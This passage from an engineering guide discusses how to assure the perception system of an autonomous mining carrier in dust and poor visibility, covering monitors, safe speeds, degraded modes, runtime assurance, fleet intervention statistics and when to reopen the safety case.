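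NHTSA has not established a defect in this case. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) reports that the regulator must conduct an engineering analysis before it can pursue a recall. NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions in July 2026, with answers due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) then extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September. The case appears to have still been open, with no recall, in early December 2026.

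### Questions for an assessor

Most of the questions in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) apply to any vehicle that monitors its own perception. The right-hand column adapts some of them to the carrier.

| What NHTSA requested | What to ask the carrier's developer |
|---|---|
| Time from when an obscurity comes into view until the system recognises it | How long can a dust cloud cover the planned path before the monitor raises an alarm? |
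| Times from recognition to the alert, and from the alert to disengagement | When does the planner receive the alarm, and when does the remote operator? |
| Conditions the system cannot recognise | Which rows of the domain table have no working monitor? |
| Detection distance in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | At what distance does the model first report a person at 100, 50 and 25 m visibility? |
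| Number of training and test examples with fog, glare and dust | How many separate dust clouds do the monitor's training and test data contain? |
| Counts of correct and false alarms, and the threshold | What are these counts for each condition, and who chose the threshold? |
| Changes that reduced false alarms, and their side effects | Did any update that reduced unnecessary stops also make the monitor miss more? |
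| Accuracy of public claims about the system | Does the sales material agree with the ODD? |

The first question, how long the monitor takes to recognise dust, is the most important and the hardest to answer from the vehicle's own records. The log shows when the monitor recognised the dust, but not when the dust arrived. The lamp and light detector suggested for the dust tests can record the arrival if the developer synchronises their clock with the vehicle's. The recognition delay is then the time between the drop in light and the alarm. The vehicle's log is enough to measure the other intervals.

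The intervals need to be added up for each person or component that is supposed to act. If the monitor takes 0.5 s, the radio link 0.3 s and a remote operator 2 s to respond, the carrier travels 22.4 m at top speed before it begins to brake. An alert to the operator therefore cannot be its only protection against sudden dust.

NHTSA also asked why Tesla had changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the sound. A monitor that detects degradation correctly can still fail to protect people if its alarm is easy to overlook. The developer should therefore treat changes to the remote operator's screen as safety changes.

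NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility excludes conditions that the vehicle can clear itself, for instance with wipers or headlights. The carrier's monitor should make a similar distinction, because a washer can remove mud from the lidar window but the carrier cannot clear the dust ahead of it.

Tesla told the regulator, NHTSA, that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. To know how often a monitor fails, a developer has to decide what to record before the first vehicle enters service.

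### Assuring the monitor

A learned monitor may only shift the problem to another model, which also lacks a complete specification and may fail together with the model it monitors. The runway experiment supports this concern. The out-of-model-scope monitor caught one in five errors on uncorrupted images, but only about one in 17 in heavy noise, when 81.6% of the images had errors. Dario and colleagues explain that such monitors are sensitive to the same disturbances as the model because they rely on its internal workings.

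A monitor can be reliable at its own task even when the perception model is not, because recognising that dust fills an image is usually easier than finding a worker in it. The out-of-distribution monitor, for example, rejected every image with heavy noise. This argument applies to severe, widespread degradation but not to the kneeling worker in clear air.

The tests support a claimed miss rate of at most one in 1,000, but the requirement is one in 20,000. The developer may also be tempted to use the monitor to close this gap. If the monitor caught 95% of the misses in time, the combined rate would be at most one in 20,000.

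However, the 95% would have to be measured over encounters in which the model misses someone, rather than over degraded minutes. To show 95% with 95% confidence, the developer needs 59 such encounters, and the monitor must flag all of them in time. The carrier missed nobody in its 3,000 test encounters, so there are no misses to test the monitor on. If the model misses one person in 1,000, collecting 59 misses takes about 59,000 encounters, almost as many as the 59,900 needed to demonstrate the requirement without a monitor.

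Testers can shorten this by provoking misses, for example by covering part of the lens, dirtying the lidar window, driving into the sun or raising dust far thicker than the ODD allows. Each miss by the perception model then tests the monitor. The result supports the 95% only if the provoked misses resemble those that occur in service. Tests in raised dust give fairly convincing evidence of how well the monitor detects misses caused by dust, but no evidence about misses caused by unfamiliar postures.

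Several design choices make the argument for a monitor easier:

- The most important alarms should come from simple rules and separate instruments. If a light sensor on the roof reports darkness, the alarm does not depend on the camera or on any learned model.
- An out-of-distribution monitor should run before the perception model and an out-of-model-scope monitor after it. Dario and colleagues recommend this order because the first can remove badly corrupted images that would mislead the second.
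- Silence should not count as good news. The monitor should send a regular signal that it is working, and the carrier should treat a missing signal as an alarm.
- Retraining the perception model changes its internal values, so the boxes of an out-of-model-scope monitor no longer fit. The developer has to rebuild the monitor and repeat its tests with every new version.

The monitor also contributes to the assurance case. Hodge and colleagues point out that a safety case has to show that the system will remain safe throughout its working life, and that monitoring has to record violations that would invalidate the case. For the carrier, each alarm is a small piece of evidence about the site. If the dust alarm sounds for 10% of the shift instead of the expected 2%, either the monitor or the dust has changed, and the developer needs to find out which before relying on the old failure rate.

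## Responding to degradation and keeping the safety case valid

An alarm protects nobody until the carrier acts on it. The developer can choose from five responses, listed here from mildest to most severe.

| Response | Example | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Drop from 8 to 4 m/s in dust | Brakes, grip and a known detection distance in that dust |
| Rely on other sensors | Use lidar and radar while low sun blinds the camera | The remaining sensors, with test results that exclude the camera |
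| Restrict the route | Avoid the stretch behind the haul trucks | Positioning, and another way round |
| Hand over to a remote operator | A person steers past an unfamiliar heap of spoil | The radio link, a usable picture and enough time |
| Enter a minimal risk condition | Stop in a lay-by until the dust settles | Brakes, grip and a place where standing still is safe |

Mines already treat human drivers in much the same way. *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (2026), a code of practice from the Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety, recommends written procedures for heavy rain, lightning and fog. These can include lowering speeds, closing areas, changing radio rules and stopping some or all traffic. The code also recommends clear rules for inspecting and reopening roads afterwards.

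A sensitive monitor is more practical when the vehicle responds mildly to its alerts, for example by slowing down instead of stopping. In the earlier example, the most sensitive setting flags about 33 minutes of each shift, most of them falsely. A carrier that stops for every alert loses all 33 minutes of driving, while one that halves its speed loses the equivalent of about 17.

### Choosing a safe speed

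Suppose dust cuts the distance at which the perception model detects people to 10 m. With 3 m kept as margin, the carrier has to stop within 7 m, so the stopping-distance formula gives

0.5*v* + *v*²/6 = 7,

and *v* is 5.1 m/s, rounded down. The next table repeats the calculation for other distances and for the weaker braking of a 10% downhill slope.

| Detection distance | Highest speed, braking at 3 m/s² | Highest speed, braking at 2 m/s² |
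|---|---|---|
| 17.7 m | 8.0 m/s | 6.7 m/s |
| 10 m | 5.1 m/s | 4.3 m/s |
| 7.7 m | 4.0 m/s | 3.4 m/s |
| 5 m | 2.2 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
| 3 m | 0 | 0 |

The carrier can't measure its detection distance on an empty track, so it has to infer it from the visibility, using results from staged tests. The developer's reliability claim allows only 4 m/s in visibility below 50 m, so the carrier should keep to that limit until tests support 5.1 m/s. While slowing from 8 m/s to 5.1 m/s, the carrier covers about 10 m and relies on track that it checked before the dust arrived.

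All these speeds depend on the tyres gripping. In March 2019, two autonomous haul trucks lost traction and collided at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine in Western Australia, according to *BHP blames heavy rains for autonomous trucks crash*. One was travelling at 14 km/h and the other, loaded, at 27 km/h, slightly below the carrier's top speed. BHP blamed heavy rain, though its investigation was still under way. If mud cut the carrier's braking to 1 m/s², it would need 36 m to stop from 8 m/s, and better perception would not shorten that distance. Watering the track to control dust can also create mud if the crew uses too much water.

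### Degraded modes

A degraded mode lets the vehicle keep working with reduced abilities and tighter limits. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier proposal to shrink a road vehicle's operating domain, instead of ending the trip, when a sensor failure shortens its detection range. Each of the carrier's degraded modes needs its own tests, because the claimed miss rate of 1 in 1,000 does not cover a carrier that has lost its camera.

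*Safety Diagnostics and Degraded Operational Modes for Off-road Unmanned Ground Combat Vehicles* proposes predicting critical driving situations from the changing environment, its effect on the sensors and the vehicle's current behaviour. The prediction uses a recursive Bayesian model, which updates the probability of a critical situation with each new reading.

The carrier could use the same method for dust. Suppose a dust cloud has a 2% chance of arriving in any clear second and, once present, an 80% chance of lasting another second. The visibility check raises an alarm in 90% of dusty seconds and 5% of clear ones. If the carrier starts with a 5% probability of dust, one alarm raises it to 53% and a second alarm to 93%. If the second reading is normal instead, the probability falls to about 7%. The carrier could slow down at 50% and stop at 90%, so a single false alarm would slow it only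 briefly.

The proposal's evidence consists of simulations, including two illustrative scenarios. The simulations used the same fixed set of environmental parameters as the risk calculation, so the results provide little evidence about causes of failure missing from the model.

### When stopping is dangerous

Suppose the carrier stops in dust on a haul road while a loaded truck is following at 10 m/s. The truck takes 1.5 s to react and brakes at 1.5 m/s², so it needs 48 m to stop. If the dust hides the carrier until the truck is 30 m away, the truck hits it at about 7.4 m/s (27 km/h). If the carrier had kept moving at 4 m/s, the truck would have needed a gap of only 21 m to slow to that speed without hitting it.

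The carrier may keep moving only if it can still detect people at 7.7 m. If it can't, stopping and continuing are both unsafe, and the site has to prevent the situation with longer gaps between vehicles, lay-bys at short intervals, or a traffic system that slows the trucks behind before the carrier brakes.

Road-vehicle research reaches a similar conclusion. Several researchers from the teleoperation study had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that lost its link and braked in a straight line on an urban road with another car behind it. They judged this response unsafe under their assumptions. Brettin and colleagues therefore distinguish a minimal risk condition, which can still carry unacceptable risk, from a safe state.

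A stopped vehicle can also become dangerous if it starts again unexpectedly. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes a mine where a trailer that provided wireless coverage failed and two autonomous haul trucks stopped. They stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost communication and the system was keeping a protective zone around those vehicles. Staff thought the trucks themselves had lost communication and could not resume driving, so they sent two operators to board them. When staff deactivated the last of the vehicles inside the protective zone, the zone disappeared, and the trucks sounded their horns and drove off while the operators were trying to board. One operator got into a cab and took control, and the other moved out of the second truck's path.

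The trucks had been in "exception" mode, in which they are unsafe to approach, rather than suspended, and the operators had not looked at the mode lights. The carrier therefore needs two kinds of stop. It may restart by itself after a pause for dust, but once anyone sets out to recover it, it should enter a suspended mode that only a person at the vehicle can end.

### When handover fails

A remote operator can recognise an unfamiliar object or decide that a puddle is shallow, but in dense dust the operator gets the same useless camera image as the perception model.

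The radio link may also fail for the same reason that the carrier needs help. Suppose interference is present 2% of the time and cuts the link in 40% of those cases, compared with 0.2% at other times. The link then fails about 1% of the time on average, but 40% of the time when interference makes the carrier request an operator. Quoting 99% availability in the assurance case would hide this higher failure rate.

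Brettin and colleagues consider an automated car that reaches a construction site outside its ODD and calls a remote operator to drive it through. If the link fails halfway, the operator can't control the car and the automated system was never designed for the place where it now has to act. Redundant networks help, but the manufacturer does not control the antennas or the load on the network. They propose to allow remote driving only where the vehicle can reach an adequate minimal risk condition by itself, using a dedicated system. (ISO 23793-1, a standard for these manoeuvres, takes a different view and makes them a function of the automated driving system.)

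The developer can therefore let an operator drive the carrier through dust too thick for its perception model only where it could lose the link at any point and still stop acceptably. A closed stretch with nobody on foot and no traffic behind would qualify, but a shared haul road would not.

### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance puts a simpler controller in charge when a monitor finds that the main software may be about to break a safety limit. The Department of Defense guidebook describes it as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomy, with authority to bring the vehicle to a fail-safe condition. On the carrier it could work like this:

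1. The main planner proposes a steering and throttle command.
2. A checker calculates where the carrier will be at the next check, a tenth of a second later, if it carries out the command.
3. If the simple controller could still stop the carrier from there within the track known to be clear, the command goes through. At 8 m/s this takes 18.5 m of clear track, the usual 17.7 m plus 0.8 m for the time between checks.
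4. Otherwise the simple controller takes over and brakes along a path already checked.

Engineers can verify the checker and the simple controller far more thoroughly than the software they supervise, because both follow a few fixed rules. The wrapper also works with any main software that fits its interface, so developers can change the planner without having to redo the whole safety argument. In *Ensuring Safe Control of Automated/Autonomous Ground Vehicles*, Underhill, Delecki and Sullivan (2025) also seek functional safety that lets developers change the autonomy quickly, in their case for off-road vehicles that work among people.

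The main weakness is the reliance on what is "known to be clear". If the perception model misses a kneeling worker and the checker uses the same map, the checker will approve a command that drives the vehicle into the worker. Runtime assurance protects well against a bad planner or a late reaction to measured dust, but protects against missed detections only if the checker has its own source of information. A simple rule that treats any lidar echo on the path as an obstacle would help, but the vehicle would then stop for every dust cloud. The guidebook describes defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time as a significant challenge, and notes that the wrapper itself needs verification.

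### Correcting the perception output

Another approach keeps the same controller but gives it a more cautious estimate. The method in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* learns how large perception errors can be, and for each perception output a neural network produces a set of states the vehicle might actually be in. The method then picks the riskiest state in that set that still allows a safe response, and the controller acts on it. If the carrier's model reported a worker at 20 m and the set ran from 16 to 22 m, the carrier would act as if she were at 16 m and brake immediately.

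The researchers tested the method in a driving simulator, on cars that had to stay in lane and keep their distance from a vehicle ahead. They combined three roads, six weather settings and three controllers into 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With the real perception models, only the nine in clear weather were safe, and the other 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction kept 33 of those 45 (73%) safe and lengthened the completion time by an average of 2.8%.

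The remaining 12 failed because the true state lay outside the learned set. The method's safety proof assumes that the set always contains the true state, but in held-back data it did so only 91.2% of the time. The network had learned from 5,000 examples from three hours of simulated driving. The carrier's developer would have the least data on the rare combinations of conditions where large errors are most likely.

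The correction's success depended heavily on the controller. It failed in nine of 15 scenarios with one controller, in three with another and in none with the third, although all three used the same perception models and learned sets. This is another reason to test the complete vehicle.

The method suits errors in distance or position much better than missed detections. If the model can miss a person at any distance in thick dust, a worker could be directly ahead even when the track appears empty. The riskiest state would then always include that worker, and the carrier would never move.

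### Slow changes over months

The problems described so far last seconds or hours. A safety case can also become invalid gradually over months, as sensors wear, seasons change and the vehicle starts doing new work at the site.

Burro makes small driverless carriers for farms and other outdoor sites. In The Robot Report's *Building robots for unpredictable, infrastructure-free environments* (2026), Burro co-founder Vibhor Sood looks back on eight years in the field after a successful demonstration in 2018. He writes that the same crop row looks different at dawn, midday and dusk, in summer and winter, and in dust and mud, and that temperatures range from below freezing to 49°C. He considers keeping perception and positioning reliable as sensors degrade a central unsolved problem. In *Simulation Didn’t Teach us This* (2026), Sood gives sensor interference and changing greenhouses as examples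 of conditions that no simulation predicted.

He writes that within weeks customers plan their work around the robot and become angry when it fails. This adds to the temptation to switch alarms off.

Burro's operating totals are impressive but provide little evidence about risk. The company reports more than 500 robots and 500,000 autonomous hours. Even if nobody had been hurt, that record would support only an upper limit of about six injuries per million hours. The published figures do not include injuries or interventions. RoboBusiness's speaker biography, *Vibhor Sood*, reports over 100 years of operation and a distance of more than nine times round the Earth. That averages roughly 0.4 km/h, so the robots probably stood still for much of the time. A developer who uses such records as evidence should count distance and encounters with people as well as hours.

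Routine calibration can accidentally hide gradual wear. Suppose grit scratches the carrier's lidar window over six months until it passes 80% of the light each way. Echoes from the reflective posts fall to 64% of their original strength, even after cleaning. If each calibration resets the baseline to the latest value, the monitor never raises an alarm. The developer has to keep the original echo strength on record and set a limit below which someone replaces the window.

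### A check on the whole fleet

Counting interventions can reveal slow changes from any cause. An intervention here means that a remote operator or someone on site had to stop, steer or rescue a carrier. At a normal rate of 2 per 100 km, for example, the developer expects 10 in 500 km. If interventions are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how much such counts vary by chance.

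| Distance | Expected interventions | Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 km | 10 | 19 or more | 0.7% | 62% |
| 500 km | 10 | 16 or more | 4.9% | 84% |
| 1,000 km | 20 | 32 or more | 0.8% | 91% |

With an alarm threshold of 19, the check gives a false alarm less than 1% of the time when nothing has changed, but it misses a doubled rate nearly 40% of the time. A lower threshold would detect more of these increases but cause more false alarms, while a longer distance would detect more of them but delay the warning.

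Totals for the whole fleet can hide a local problem. If the rate doubles on five carriers out of 50, the fleet's rate rises by only a tenth, and the first check in the table raises an alarm less than 2% of the time. The developer should therefore also count by site, season and software version. Checking all 50 carriers separately, however, carries about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm per round.

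Interventions also cluster on dusty days, which makes false alarms more common than the table indicates. A falling count does not always mean the carrier has become safer, because staff who have grown used to it may watch it less closely, and no count includes people it fails to detect who step aside in time.

### What should reopen the safety case

Australian mining rules provide a useful starting list of triggers for a safety review. *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (NSW Resources Regulator, 2020) summarises the law in New South Wales, which requires mines to review their safety measures before any change, when they identify a new hazard, when a measure does not control its risk, and after any incident that they must report. Reportable incidents include collisions, loss of control, and machinery that moves unexpectedly or fails to stop. The guideline also requires formal change management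 for hardware and software throughout a machine's life, and warns against widening the machine's use without a new risk assessment.

For the carrier, the developer can connect each event to the part of the safety case that it puts in doubt.

| Event | What is in doubt | Before normal work resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Collision, loss of control or unexpected movement | The argument that ruled it out | Halt every carrier with the same fault and investigate |
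| Confirmed missed person, even without harm | The miss rate in that condition | Try to reproduce the miss; exclude the condition meanwhile |
| More dust or more interventions than expected | The operational profile or the failure rates | Find the cause and recalculate the claim |
| New site, season, task or type of truck | The match between tests and use | Survey the site and test the new combinations |
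| New, moved or repaired sensor | The claim that the hardware matches the tests | Check alignment and repeat the reference tests |
| New perception software | The measured miss rate | Retest the model and its monitors |
| Someone overrides a safety function | The claim that it acts when needed | Find out why, and remove the reason or the override |

### What to log

Each record should include the software version, the sensor set, the calibration date, the driving mode and the readings for every condition in the domain table. For each encounter, the carrier should store the distance at which the model first detected the person. For every alarm, stop and intervention, it should keep the raw sensor data from 30 seconds before to 30 seconds after, the state of the radio link and the name of whoever released the vehicle.

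A missed person usually triggers no alarm, so the developer also needs random samples of ordinary driving and independent video. With the earlier figures, 50 carriers have about 3,300 encounters a month. If reviewers checked a full month of video and found no misses, the current data would again support the claim of 1 in 1,000.

### Retesting after an update

Retraining resets the count of failure-free encounters, so each new model needs another 3,000 to support the same claim. Staging them all would be slow, but recordings can supply much of the evidence.

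1. State what changed and which claims depend on it. A new map format may leave the perception evidence intact, while new model weights do not.
2. Replay held-back recordings on the carrier's own computer, including every earlier miss.
3. Stage the hardest encounters again, such as a kneeling mannequin in dust at night, and repeat the monitor tests.
4. Run the new version in shadow mode, in which it processes live sensor data on working carriers while the old version drives. Reviewers examine each disagreement, and a sample of the cases where both report an empty track.
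5. Release the new version to a few carriers, at reduced speed at first, and keep the old version ready to restore.

The held-back recordings become weaker evidence with repeated use. A model that misses one person in 1,000 on average has a 5% chance of completing a 3,000-encounter test without a miss. If the developer tests ten such models and releases whichever passes, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The developer should record every attempt and add new encounters for the final test.

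The first carriers to get the new version also need their own fleet check. If five of them each drive 50 km per shift, they cover 500 km in two shifts. At that distance, the check would still miss a doubled intervention rate 38% of the time. Waiting two more shifts before updating the other 45 carriers reduces that chance to about 9%.
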